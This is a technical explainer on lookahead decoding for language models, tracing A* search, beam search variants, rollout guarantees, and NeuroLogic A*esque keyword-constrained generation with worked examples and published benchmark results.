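# A*-style lookahead search for constrained and aligned text generation

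## Generating text as a search problem, and what A* search adds

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes the prefix (the prompt and everything generated so far) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, the decoding algorithm, picks one token and appends it to the prefix, and the process repeats. Lookahead search is a family of decoding algorithms that evaluate possible continuations before choosing a token. For each of a few candidate tokens, the algorithm has the model continue for a while, scores this trial continuation (the lookahead), and uses the score to help choose the next token. It then usually discards the lookahead. The idea comes from A* search, a path-finding algorithm from 1968, and one of the main systems, from 2021, is called NeuroLogic A*esque.

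Looking ahead is useful because many requirements apply to the finished text. A hard constraint is a requirement that a text either meets or fails, such as containing the word "snow" or staying under ten words. A soft reward is a graded score for a quality such as harmlessness, and it usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score texts. Next-token probabilities carry little information about either. A text that must stay under ten words has failed once it reaches the tenth, but one that must contain "snow" can't fail until it ends, because the word may still appear in the last sentence.

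### From next-token probabilities to whole texts

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix before it. Such products soon become tiny, so decoding algorithms work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

Probabilities are at most 1, so each term in the sum is at most zero, and adding tokens to a text never raises its log-probability.

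Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, often from only the few most likely tokens. Beam search maintains k prefixes. At each step, it appends every possible token to each prefix, keeps the k extended prefixes with the highest log-probability, and permanently discards the rest. Implementations differ on when to stop. According to *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022), the popular ones stop once k texts have finished, return the best of them, and discard any unfinished prefixes.

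Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in _NEUROLOGIC A*esque Decoding_, treat decoding as a search through a tree, in which the prefixes are the states and adding a token is the move from one state to the next. A very small tree is enough to show the trouble with short-sighted moves. Suppose the prompt is "The visitors" and every text ends after two more tokens, with these probabilities:

| First token | Its probability | Likeliest second token | Its probability | Probability of the text | Log-probability |
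|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| took | 0.40 | photos | 0.50 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| were | 0.35 | late | 0.60 | 0.21 | −1.56 |
| shook | 0.25 | hands | 0.96 | 0.24 | −1.43 |

Greedy decoding starts with "took" and produces "The visitors took photos", which has probability 0.20. Beam search with k = 2 keeps "took" and "were", drops "shook", and produces "The visitors were late", which has probability 0.21. The most likely text is "The visitors shook hands". Although "shook" is the least likely of the three tokens, "hands" almost always follows it, whereas many different tokens could follow "took".

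One can check every ending in a tree of this size, but for a real model that is infeasible. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe.

### How A* works

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, addressed this problem for graphs in general, using the shortest road between two cities as their example. Their algorithm gives each city n that it has reached a value f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining length. The algorithm always continues from the city with the lowest value. For h, they suggest the straight-line distance to the destination,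 because no road can be shorter than that.

For text, log-probabilities take the place of road lengths, and the highest value wins instead of the lowest:

f(prefix) = s(prefix) + h(prefix)

where s is the log-probability of the prefix and h estimates what the best continuation will add. A* holds prefixes in a queue and takes out the one with the highest f. If this is a finished text, the algorithm returns it and stops. Otherwise it appends every possible token, works out f for each extended prefix, and puts them all into the queue. Nothing leaves the queue except from the front, so A* can leave a branch alone for a hundred steps and still come back to it.

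A* returns the best possible text if the heuristic is admissible. For costs, this means that h never overestimates the cost to come. For log-probabilities and rewards, it means that h never underestimates the best possible future. To see why this works, suppose A* is about to return a finished text although a better one exists. Some prefix of the better text must still be in the queue. Its f is at least the better text's score, because s is exact and an admissible h is at least what the best continuation adds. The prefix therefore has a higher f than the finished text, so it would have been at the front of the queue instead.

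Since future log-probabilities are at most zero, h = 0 is always admissible, but it is uninformative because it assumes that every prefix could continue with probability 1. In the example, the queue first holds "took" (−0.92), "were" (−1.05) and "shook" (−1.39). With h = 0, A* expands all three in that order, since each has a higher value than any finished text found so far, and then "shook hands" comes to the front at −1.43. A* finds the right answer but saves no work. If h gave the exact log-probability of the best second token, "shook" would start in front and A* would expand neither of the others. Hart and colleagues make the same point about roads, where a tighter bound keeps the guarantee and generally means fewer cities to examine.

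A pessimistic heuristic can make A* return a suboptimal text. If h is exact for "took" and "were" but gives −0.50 for "shook" instead of the true −0.04, the value of "shook" falls to −1.89. A* then expands "were" instead, finds "were late" at −1.56, and stops with the second-best text.

A limited loss of this kind is sometimes acceptable. Weighted A*, which Pohl proposed in 1970, multiplies the heuristic by a number λ greater than one so that the search moves toward the goal sooner. If h is admissible, the cost of the path it finds is at most λ times the minimum. For text, this means the output's probability is at least the best probability raised to the power λ. With λ = 2, the output in the example would have a probability of at least 0.24², or about 0.06. Lu and colleagues compare the heuristic weight in their own method to Pohl's, but the bound does not carry over because it requires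 the queue and an admissible h.

### What a faithful use of A* saves

Full A* is too expensive for a neural language model, since in the worst case it visits the whole tree. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *Best-First Beam Search*, asked what remains of it if one allows only k prefixes of each length. They wrote a single algorithm whose settings yield the familiar methods:

| Method | Which prefix comes next | Prefixes per length | Heuristic |
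|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | the shortest | k | zero |
| Best-first beam search | the one with the highest score | k | zero |
| A* beam search | the one with the highest score plus heuristic | k | any admissible one |
| A* | the one with the highest score plus heuristic | no limit | any admissible one |

Best-first beam search returns exactly the same texts as ordinary beam search. Ordinary beam search has to extend k prefixes at every length, even if some of them already look poor. The best-first version always extends the prefix with the highest log-probability, whatever its length. Because log-probability only falls as a prefix grows, the algorithm can safely take two shortcuts. Once it has extended k prefixes of a given length, it can delete all shorter ones that are still waiting, since they would fall off the beam anyway. It can also stop when the first finished text reaches the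 front of the queue.

On a German–English translation set, this cut the average number of model calls per sentence from 229 to 169 with k = 10, and from 9,770 to 1,168 with k = 500. For news summaries with k = 10, it fell from 435 to 305. Model calls took up more than 99% of the computing time in these experiments, so making fewer calls reduces computing time almost proportionally. However, the algorithm can need more memory, because it may have to store k prefixes for every length, while beam search stores k in total.

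All of this holds for h = 0. With pruning, even an admissible heuristic breaks the equivalence, because a prefix that the heuristic overrates can push a better one off the beam. Meister and colleagues tested a heuristic that favours longer translations and found that, with k = 10 on the German–English set, the search missed beam search's result for 54.7% of the sentences. Losing the guarantee did not make the translations worse on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. They scored 33.8, against 33.7 for a separately tuned variant that makes no such errors.

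### Why lookahead methods give up admissibility

An admissible heuristic for constraints and rewards is easy to find but doesn't help rank candidates. Suppose a finished text earns a bonus if it contains "snow". The word could still appear at any point before the end, so without trying every continuation, the only admissible estimate for a prefix that lacks it is the full bonus. Every such prefix therefore gets the same estimate. The same problem arises with a soft reward whose maximum is known.

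A lookahead distinguishes between candidates, but it is not an admissible heuristic. It scores a single continuation generated by the model, out of very many possible ones. If that continuation runs to the end of the text, its score can at most equal that of the best continuation and will usually be lower, and A* can miss the best output when its heuristic underestimates future scores. If the continuation stops after a few tokens, the estimate can be too high or too low, because it omits whatever the later tokens would add or subtract.

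The lookahead methods also drop the queue. They keep one prefix, or the k prefixes of a beam, extend each by one token at a time, and never return to a discarded prefix. With an admissible heuristic, a bad estimate makes A* slower, but in these methods it can prevent the search from ever finding the text it should. The paper on DeAL (2024), a framework for steering a model towards constraints and rewards during decoding, nevertheless uses the name A* for a search of this kind. Lu and colleagues were more careful and called their method "A*esque". It keeps the expansion and pruning of beam search and takes only the estimate of the future from A*, adding to each candidate's log-probability an estimate of whether further keywords will appear.

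### What a simulation to the end guarantees

The theory of rollout, from dynamic programming, fits these methods better. For each possible next move, rollout simulates all the remaining moves with a fixed base policy, then makes the move with the best outcome. *Rollout Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2010) presents this as a way to improve a given heuristic. A lookahead is the same kind of simulation, typically with greedy decoding as the base policy.

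Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains*, applied rollout to language models, with greedy decoding as the base policy and the probability of the whole text as the outcome. After "The visitors", the three greedy simulations end with probabilities of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.24, so rollout picks "shook". Li and Bertsekas prove that the finished text is never less likely than the greedy one. At the first token, one simulation starts with greedy decoding's own choice and reproduces the greedy text, so the winning simulation is at least as likely as that text. At each later token, one simulation reproduces the rest of the previous winner, so the new winner is at least as likely as the previous one. At the last token, the winning simulation is the finished text.

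The argument holds if the base policy, when started one step further along its own sequence, produces the rest of that sequence. *A Nonmyopic Approach to Cost-Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2021) defines this property, usually called sequential consistency. Greedy decoding has it if ties are always broken the same way. Drawing a single random sample does not, because a second sample seldom repeats the first. A weaker condition, sequential improvement, is also enough. Some condition is necessary, because it is easy to construct cases where sequential improvement fails and rollout does worse than its base policy, as *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020) notes.

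Rollout does no worse than greedy selection, but sometimes it does no better. Li and Bertsekas show this with a three-state example. From state 1, the process stays put with probability p, which is above one half, or moves to state 2. From state 2, it returns to state 1 with probability p or moves to state 3, where it remains with certainty. With p = 0.6 and ten steps, moving through state 2 to state 3 has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, whereas staying in state 1 has probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Rollout still stays in state 1, because its simulation from state 2 takes the more likely transition back to state 1 and never reaches state 3. Li and Bertsekas recover the best route by trying every pair of moves before starting the simulation. In text generation, a greedy lookahead can likewise miss a good continuation that requires two unlikely tokens in a row.

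Lookahead methods usually stop the simulation after d tokens to save time, but then the guarantee no longer holds. For example, suppose a text has three tokens and two candidates for the first, A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. Greedy decoding from A continues with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9. After B comes a token with probability 0.9, then a choice among ten equally likely endings. A lookahead of one token compares 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and chooses B. No text that starts with B and its likely successor has a probability above 0.036, whereas greedy decoding would have chosen A and reached 0.27. The usual fix in control theory is to add an estimate of everything after the cutoff, as in *Reinforcement Learning for POMDP* (2020). According to *Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP* (2020), results improve as this estimate approaches the base policy's true cost,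 though it can also be set to zero. A text lookahead that scores only its d tokens in effect sets the estimate to zero.

Li and Bertsekas regard the known cases where truncation does harm as artificial and apparently rare, and their experiments support this view for log-probability. On 50 random chains of 100 states, small enough to compute the optimum, rollout closed roughly 60 to 90% of the gap between greedy decoding and the optimum over 100 steps. Ten-step simulations did nearly as well as full ones. They then fine-tuned a GPT model with 124 million parameters, small by current standards, on the writings of James A. Michener and generated 200 tokens from each of 20 openings, with ten candidates per step. Both full and ten-step simulations beat greedy decoding on all 20. But log-probability accumulates with every token, so ten tokens give some indication of the next hundred, whereas whether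 a keyword appears can depend on a single token far beyond the point where the simulation stops.

Lookahead methods also differ from rollout by including a log-probability term. Where the aim is a reward or a constraint, rollout would pick the candidate whose simulated text has the best outcome. A lookahead method picks the candidate with the highest sum of the log-probability so far and λ times the outcome, so a likely candidate with a poor outcome can win. Suppose the base policy's own next token has probability 0.1 and leads to a text with the keyword (outcome 1), while another token has probability 0.8 and leads to a text without it (outcome 0). With λ = 1, the sums are −1.30 and −0.22, so the method chooses the text without the keyword, although the base policy alone would have included it.

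Using greedy decoding as the base policy gives some protection here. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so if the search keeps only one prefix and runs each simulation to the end, the extra term can only favour the base policy's choice, and the outcome cannot get worse. This protection is lost when the beam holds several prefixes, because a prefix that leads to failure can displace a less likely one that leads to success.

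### When the likeliest text is the wrong text

Both guarantees are about the score, and Li and Bertsekas leave open whether more likely text is better. Stahlberg and Byrne had already tested this for machine translation by building a search that always finds the most likely translation. Their method first uses beam search to produce one complete translation. It then searches the tree depth-first and abandons any prefix whose log-probability is below that of the best complete translation found so far. Further tokens can only lower the log-probability, so this pruning never discards a better-scoring translation. The same reasoning justifies setting h = 0 in A*.

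They compared beam search with exact search on 2,169 English news sentences, using a standard English–German model. Beam search with k = 10 reached a BLEU score of 30.3, although it missed the model's most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Exact search always found that translation, but its BLEU score was 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, meaning that the model gave its highest probability to stopping before the first word.

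The empty translation can score highest because each added token lowers a translation's probability. A translation of thirty tokens at 0.8 each has a probability of about 0.0012, so the empty translation scores higher if the model assigns a probability of just 0.002 to ending the text immediately. Long sentences were therefore the worst affected, and above 40 tokens the most likely translation was nearly always empty. A larger and more carefully built model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of the sentences. In *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), the empty string is still commonly the top-scoring output. These are dedicated translation models, and the percentages may not hold for a present-day chat model.

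Changing the objective only partly solved the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source length, the most likely ones were no longer empty but were still far too short. Dividing the log-probability by the length fixed this, but exact search then scored 36.4 BLEU on the sentences for which it finished in time, while plain beam search with k = 10 scored 37.0 on the same sentences. Beam search had been doing well partly because its errors kept it from finding the translations the model scored highest. A wider beam makes fewer of these errors, and in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), BLEU peaks at k = 10 and then declines as the translations become too short.

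Lookahead methods for constraints and rewards search for text that maximizes a combined objective rather than likelihood alone. Lu and colleagues write this objective as F(y) = log p(y) + H(y), where H scores the finished text. For a hard constraint, H can be a large penalty for each unmet requirement. For a soft reward, it can be λ times the reward model's score. The benefit of a better search therefore depends on H. If H only checks for keywords, a sentence that crams them all in gets the highest H score, and only the log-probability term penalizes it.

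## NeuroLogic A*esque: a short lookahead for required keywords

NeuroLogic A*esque adds one term to the score of an earlier algorithm, NeuroLogic, and changes nothing else. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) introduced NeuroLogic for generating text that must contain certain phrases and must not contain others. NeuroLogic is a beam search that tracks which of these constraints each prefix has met, and its score depends only on what the prefix already contains. The added term estimates how likely a required phrase that is still missing is to appear in the next few tokens.

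### The CommonGen task

Much of the evidence for both algorithms comes from a single benchmark, *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). A model is given a few everyday words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and must write a sentence that uses all of them to describe an ordinary scene. Inflected forms count, so "throws" satisfies "throw". The 1,497 test items have four or five keywords each. No pair of keywords from a test item occurs together in the training items, so a model can't simply reuse a scene from its training. Human-written sentences for the test items average about 13 words.

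Coverage is the share of required keywords that appear in the output. CommonGen averages this share over all items (soft coverage), which is more lenient than the share of sentences that contain every keyword (hard coverage). For example, if soft coverage is 97% and each sentence that misses a keyword lacks just one of its four or five, then 12 to 15% of sentences miss a keyword. All coverage figures below are soft.

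Coverage doesn't measure whether a sentence makes sense. "A dog throws a frisbee" contains three of the keywords above and is grammatical, but it describes the wrong scene. So researchers also compare the output with the human-written sentences, often using BLEU-4, which is based on shared runs of up to four words. When Lin and colleagues scored the human sentences against one another, they got a BLEU-4 of 46.5 and a coverage of 99.3%.

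They also tried dynamic beam allocation, an existing decoding method that reserves places on the beam for prefixes with more keywords, but it made the sentences worse. With a fine-tuned GPT-2, BLEU-4 fell from 23.7 to 20.6 while coverage stayed near 79%. With the larger T5 model, BLEU-4 fell from 32.0 to 18.7, and even coverage fell, from 95% to 84%.

### Constraints as clauses

NeuroLogic takes its constraints as a list of clauses, and the text must satisfy all of them. Each clause lists one or more alternatives, each requiring or forbidding a phrase. This is conjunctive normal form, which can express any combination of "and", "or" and "not". In cooking examples from Lu and colleagues, "oil and (pork or beef)" requires oil and a protein, while "(not oil) and (pork or beef)" requires an oil-free dish with a protein. In CommonGen, each keyword becomes a clause that lists its inflections, so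 "throw" becomes "throw or throws or threw or thrown or throwing".

While the text is still growing, it matters whether a clause can change between met and unmet. Take an invented recipe that so far reads "Fry the onions in butter":

| Clause | Now | Can this change? |
|---|---|---|
| pork or beef | unmet | yes, if either word appears |
| no butter | unmet | no |
| no oil | met | yes, if "oil" appears |
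| onion or onions | met | no |

Later words can't remove a required or forbidden phrase once it has appeared. NeuroLogic stops tracking a clause when its state is permanent.

NeuroLogic uses a beam to search for a text with a high value of its probability minus a large penalty for each unmet clause.

### How NeuroLogic chooses what to keep

With k = 20 and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, beam search produces about a million extended prefixes at each step and has to reduce them to 20. NeuroLogic first drops every prefix with a permanently unmet clause, because no continuation can satisfy that clause. Of the rest, it keeps those that are among the α most likely and have one of the β highest counts of met clauses. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on CommonGen, α was 50 and β was 2, so only prefixes with the highest or second-highest count survived. For the untuned model, α was 500,000, or about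 half of all extended prefixes, because an untuned model often gives a required keyword a very low probability, and a small α would remove the prefixes that end in it.

NeuroLogic groups the surviving prefixes by exactly which clauses they have permanently met. Prefixes with only "dog" form one group, prefixes with "dog" and "throw" form another, and so on. It then fills the beam in rotation, taking the best remaining prefix from each group, starting with the group whose best prefix scores highest. Taking the 20 best survivors by score alone would fill the beam with fluent prefixes that contain the easy keywords but lack the hard ones. With rotation, an unlikely prefix that contains "frisbee" can keep its place even when many likelier ones contain only "dog".

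Earlier methods also grouped prefixes by the constraints they had met. Constrained beam search runs a separate beam for every combination of met constraints, which makes 32 beams for five keywords. Grid beam search groups prefixes only by the number of met constraints, which makes six beams. Dynamic beam allocation uses the same groups but divides a single beam among them. NeuroLogic groups prefixes by combination and also shares a single beam among the groups, so the number of model calls does not grow with the number of keywords.

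Within a group, NeuroLogic ranks the prefixes by a score, which the later paper writes as

f(prefix) = log p(prefix) + λ₁ × (the largest completed share of any missing phrase)

If the constraint is "apple tree" and the prefix ends in "an apple", the completed share is one half. This bonus steers the search toward finishing a phrase it has begun. When generation ends, NeuroLogic returns the highest-scoring text among those that meet the most clauses.

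These rules raised coverage without the loss of quality that the older methods suffered. Lu and colleagues compared several decoding methods on CommonGen, all with the same fine-tuned GPT-2:

| Decoding method | Coverage (%) | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 82.2 | 24.7 |
| Grid beam search | 97.2 | 16.8 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 97.4 | 18.6 |
| NeuroLogic | 97.7 | 26.7 |

Dynamic beam allocation reached high coverage in this comparison, unlike in Lin and colleagues' test, but both teams found that it lowered BLEU. NeuroLogic had the largest effect without fine-tuning. Plain beam search on an untuned GPT-2 covered 8.3% of the keywords, because the model generates text unrelated to the keyword list. NeuroLogic raised this to 96.0%.

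NeuroLogic's clauses can also forbid words, which mattered in recipe generation, where the text had to mention every given ingredient and no others. Compared with beam search, NeuroLogic raised ingredient coverage from 86.5% to 95.8% and cut invented ingredients from 14.3 to 0.6 per hundred given. In translation, Lu and colleagues required the correctly gendered word for each person and forbade the opposite one. From English to German, the share of people translated with the correct gender rose from 60.5% to 91.0%.

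### What the lookahead adds

NeuroLogic gives its bonus for a half-finished phrase only once the phrase has begun. A single-token keyword can't be half-finished, so it never earns the bonus, and on CommonGen the bonus was turned off anyway (λ₁ = 0). Until a keyword appears, NeuroLogic's score therefore doesn't distinguish prefixes that lead towards it from those that lead away. The algorithm only preserves prefixes that already contain a keyword, even if it is awkwardly placed.

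Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the keywords "car", "drive" and "snow" and the prefix "I drive my car during the". The next word could be "summer" (probability 0.4) or "winter" (probability 0.2). A decoder that considers only the text so far would choose "summer", even though "snow" is still missing and fits far more easily after "winter".

A*esque adds the following term to the score of each candidate:

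h = λ₂ × log (the highest probability of any missing phrase at any position along the lookahead)

To compute the lookahead heuristic, the model continues the candidate for d tokens. At each position, it produces probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which the algorithm uses to find the probability of each missing phrase there. For a phrase of several tokens, this is the product of their probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The algorithm takes the logarithm of the highest phrase probability, multiplies it by the heuristic weight λ₂, and adds the result to the candidate's score.

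An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the choice. The log-probabilities of the two extended prefixes are −1.0 for "summer" and −1.6 for "winter". The highest probability of "snow" along the lookahead is 0.001 after "summer" and 0.2 after "winter", and λ₂ is 0.25.

| Candidate | Log-probability | Chance of "snow" ahead | Lookahead term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| summer | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.25 × −6.91 = −1.73 | −2.73 |
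| winter | −1.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 × −1.61 = −0.40 | −2.00 |

"Winter" wins, although "summer" was the likelier word.

The term depends on probabilities, so a phrase counts toward the score even if the lookahead never contains it. Suppose the lookahead after "winter" is "through the mountains", because the model gives "mountains" a probability of 0.3 at the last position and "snow" only 0.2. If the algorithm only checked the lookahead's text for the keyword, it would not find "snow" after either candidate, and the term would not favor "winter". Because the algorithm uses the probability of 0.2 instead, the scores in the table stay the same. Greedy lookaheads rarely contain the exact keyword, so checking their text would usually return zero for every candidate.

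Because of the logarithm, the term depends on ratios between probabilities rather than differences. A rise in the keyword's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 helps a candidate as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. With λ₂ = 0.25, each adds 0.58 to the score. The term can therefore rank candidates even when the keyword is improbable after all of them, as is usual early in a sentence.

λ₂ controls how far the search departs from the model's own preferences. In the example, the search chooses "winter" if λ₂ is above about 0.11. Lu and colleagues used 0.05 for translation and for generating text from tables. At that value, "summer" would score −1.35 and "winter" −1.68, so the search would choose "summer". On CommonGen, they used 0.25 for the fine-tuned model and 0.175 for the untuned one.

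The lookahead uses only the most probable missing phrase. If "snow" and "tyre" are both missing, a candidate that makes both likely gets no higher a lookahead score than one that makes only "snow" likely. In effect, the search pursues one keyword at a time, and once that keyword appears, the next most probable one replaces it in the formula. This works well with NeuroLogic's grouping because, in a task such as CommonGen, the prefixes in a group have met the same clauses, so they lack the same keywords and their lookahead terms are directly comparable.

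The new term also corrects a weakness in how the old bonus scores longer phrases. After "The boy climbs an apple", NeuroLogic gives half credit for "apple tree" no matter how likely "tree" is to follow. With the lookahead, the credit depends on the probability the model assigns to the full phrase.

### Greedy, soft, beam and sampling lookaheads

The algorithm still needs a rule for continuing a candidate, and Lu and colleagues compared four.

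The greedy lookahead uses greedy decoding and yields a single continuation. It is cheap and has no settings besides its length.

The soft lookahead also follows one path, but it doesn't choose a single token at each step. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The soft lookahead averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds this average to the model as if it were the next token. A temperature setting controls the weights. Near zero, the most likely token has all the weight, as in the greedy lookahead, while at very high temperatures every token has the same weight.

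The beam lookahead runs a small beam search from the candidate and returns several likely continuations. The sampling lookahead draws several at random according to the model's probabilities, so it can reach continuations that a beam search would leave out. Both methods score the candidate using the continuation with the highest value of h.

The type of lookahead made little difference on CommonGen. With the fine-tuned GPT-2, BLEU-4 was 28.2 for the greedy lookahead, 28.2 for the beam lookahead with five continuations and 27.9 for the sampling lookahead with four, and coverage varied only between 97.6% and 97.8%. On the validation set, adding continuations helped up to a point, which was 11 for the beam lookahead. A well-chosen temperature made the soft lookahead slightly better than the greedy one. These gains are small for the extra computation, and the greedy lookahead was the fastest.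 Lu and colleagues ran only the greedy lookahead on CommonGen with the untuned model, because of the computation required.

A single greedy path is probably enough here because the formula uses the whole probability distribution at each position, so it gives a usable number even if that path doesn't contain "snow". A text-matching method would need many continuations before one contained the word.

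### Better sentences or more keywords?

Lu and colleagues used the same pruning and grouping for NeuroLogic and A*esque, and on CommonGen also the same beam size and limits, so differences in the results come from the lookahead. For most tasks, the language model was GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, a 2019 model that is very small by current standards. The table lists NeuroLogic first and A*esque with a greedy lookahead second. Human judges gave the ratings on a scale from 1 to 3.

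| Task and model | Coverage (%) | BLEU | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 97.7 → 97.8 | 26.7 → 28.2 | 2.50 → 2.59 |
| CommonGen, untuned GPT-2 | 96.7 → 97.1 | 24.7 → 28.6 | 2.50 → 2.70 |
| Questions from keywords, untuned GPT-2 | 90.6 → 100.0 | 11.2 → 14.7 | 2.51 → 2.76 |
| Translation with required terms, small translation model | 95.1 → 95.8 | 26.5 → 26.7 | – |
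| Text from tables, GPT-2 fine-tuned on 0.1% of the data | 97.6 → 100.0 | 47.6 → 49.2 | – |

On CommonGen, the lookahead helps almost entirely by improving the quality of the sentences. NeuroLogic already included nearly all the keywords, and the lookahead raised coverage by at most 0.4 points. But BLEU-4 rose by 3.9 points for the untuned model, more than the few extra keywords can explain, so the words around the keywords must have improved.

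The published examples are consistent with this. For "dog", "scrub", "soap" and "water", grid beam search produced "Soap and water scrubbed dog with a towel." NeuroLogic produced "A dog is scrubbing his paws with soap and water", and A*esque produced "A man is scrubbing a dog with soap and water." All three sentences use all four keywords, but only the last describes an everyday scene. For "cut", "piece", "use" and "wood", NeuroLogic produced the fragment "Piece of wood used for cutting", whereas A*esque produced a sentence about a man cutting a piece of wood with a circular saw. The researchers selected these examples, but judges' average ratings on 100 test items for the untuned model also rose, from 2.52 to 2.70 for plausibility and from 2.64 to 2.78 for language quality.

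The judges also rated the untuned model with A*esque higher overall (2.70) than the fine-tuned model with any of the compared methods (2.60 at best). The decoding algorithm thus made up for the lack of some 32,000 training items. The margin is narrow, though, for 100 items with three judges each. The judges' agreement on the four questions ranged from 0.36 to 0.46 (1 is perfect), which Lu and colleagues call fair to moderate.

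The lookahead improved constraint coverage most in question generation. The task is to write a question containing about three given keywords. The question must begin with a word such as "what" or "who", and its second or third word must be an auxiliary verb or a form of "to be". There was no training or development data, so Lu and colleagues reused the settings from CommonGen. Coverage rose from 90.6% to 100%, which means that, apart from rounding, all 300 questions in the test set contained all their keywords.

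The examples show why looking ahead matters more here. Given the keywords "controversial", "aspect" and "imperialism", NeuroLogic produced "Whose imperialism is it, anyway?" The question is fluent and has the required form, but it ends after five words without two of the three keywords. The opening "Whose imperialism" left no natural place for the other two. A*esque began differently and produced "What is the most controversial aspect of imperialism?" Lu and colleagues attribute the large gain to a harder search problem, since the model had no training for the task and had to satisfy rules about keywords and sentence form together.

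The questions also made more sense. NeuroLogic combined "waste", "water" and "heat" into "How much water is waste heat?", which contains every keyword but is meaningless. Meaningfulness ratings rose by 0.25, while grammar and fluency ratings rose by only 0.05 and 0.06. The instructions for the overall rating listed these three qualities but not the keywords, so better keyword coverage alone does not explain the rise in that rating. Agreement among the judges was lower than on CommonGen, at 0.25 to 0.30.

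The translation results are weaker evidence. The test set has 414 English sentences, each containing one or more technical terms that had to be translated with specified German equivalents. The share of required terms used rose from 95.2% to 95.8% for the 378 sentences with one term, and from 93.7% to 96.5% for the 36 with two or more. Lu and colleagues present the larger gain as a sign that the lookahead helps most with complex constraints, but if each of those 36 sentences had exactly two terms, a gain of 2.8 points would amount to two terms out of 72. With Marian, a stronger translation system, the overall share rose from 97.1% to 97.2%.

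In the table task, the model had to turn structured data into a description that mentions every given fact. After fine-tuning on 0.1% of the training data, GPT-2 with plain beam search covered 73.6% of the facts. NeuroLogic raised coverage to 97.6%, and the lookahead raised it to 100%. The lookahead also improved text quality over NeuroLogic, but the gain shrank as the training data grew, from 1.6 BLEU points with 0.1% of the data to 1.1 points with 0.5% and about half a point with 1% or 5%. A well-trained model already tends to choose words that lead to the required facts, so the lookahead has less to correct.

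That pattern limits what one can infer about current systems. GPT-2 without fine-tuning can't follow a request to use certain words, so getting the keywords into the text was left entirely to the decoding algorithm. Newer models can take the keywords as an instruction. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses *CommonGen*'s test items to measure how well language models meet keyword constraints from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning. Later decoding algorithms that estimate future text without generating it have outperformed A*esque on this benchmark.

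### Why a longer lookahead stops helping

When Lu and colleagues tested a single greedy lookahead on the CommonGen validation set, results improved up to a length of about 5 to 7 tokens and then got worse. They note that, in theory, infinitely many lookaheads of infinite length would lead the search to the best text, but say the distant future is probably too hard to approximate. The way the lookahead term works suggests two more specific reasons.

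A lookahead is a guess about what the search will generate, and each token in it depends on the guesses before it. Suppose the search keeps each greedy token with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The first five tokens then match the final text about 33% of the time, and the first twelve only about 7%. A high probability for "snow" at the twelfth position depends on the eleven tokens before it, which most likely won't all appear in the final text. The theoretical ideal would also require many different continuations, so making a single guess longer doesn't bring the search closer to it.

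The other reason is that only the highest probability counts. A greedy lookahead of twelve tokens starts with the same five tokens as a lookahead of five, so the extra positions can raise a candidate's highest value but never lower it. With enough tokens, even a poor candidate may reach a place where the keyword would fit. In the invented example, the lookahead after "summer" might continue with "and in winter through the", where "snow" again has a probability of 0.2. Both candidates would then have a lookahead term of −0.40, and "summer" would win with −1.40 against −2.00. The term would no longer show which candidate brings the keyword closer, because it does not depend on distance within the lookahead.

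The peak also depends on the task. CommonGen sentences average about 13 words, so five to seven tokens cover much of the sentence, and a much longer lookahead can run past its end. For other tasks, Lu and colleagues tried values from 5 to 40 and chose 7 tokens for generating text from tables and 35 for translation. They don't explain the difference, but a translation has to follow its source sentence, so a greedy guess should stay close to the eventual text for longer than when the model invents a scene. A required term may also belong near the end of a long sentence, and a five-token lookahead could not reach it until late in generation.

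Even the short lookahead is expensive. On CommonGen, A*esque took 19.24 seconds per sentence, compared with 2.04 for NeuroLogic and 0.20 for beam search.

### Lookahead without constraints

The same search can run without keywords. In this version, the lookahead term is λ times the log-probability of the lookahead, so a candidate scores higher if the model gives its lookahead a higher probability. With λ = 1, this would rank candidates by the log-probability of the prefix and lookahead together. A smaller λ gives the lookahead less weight than the tokens already chosen.

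Lu and colleagues tested this on short everyday stories. A fine-tuned GPT-2 received the first sentence and wrote the rest, either with a beam search of four prefixes or by sampling from the five most likely tokens. For sampling, they adjusted the probabilities of these five tokens by the lookahead term, rescaled them to sum to 1, and then drew a token. The lookahead was only 4 tokens long for beam search, with a weight of 0.6, and 3 tokens long for sampling, with a weight of 0.5.

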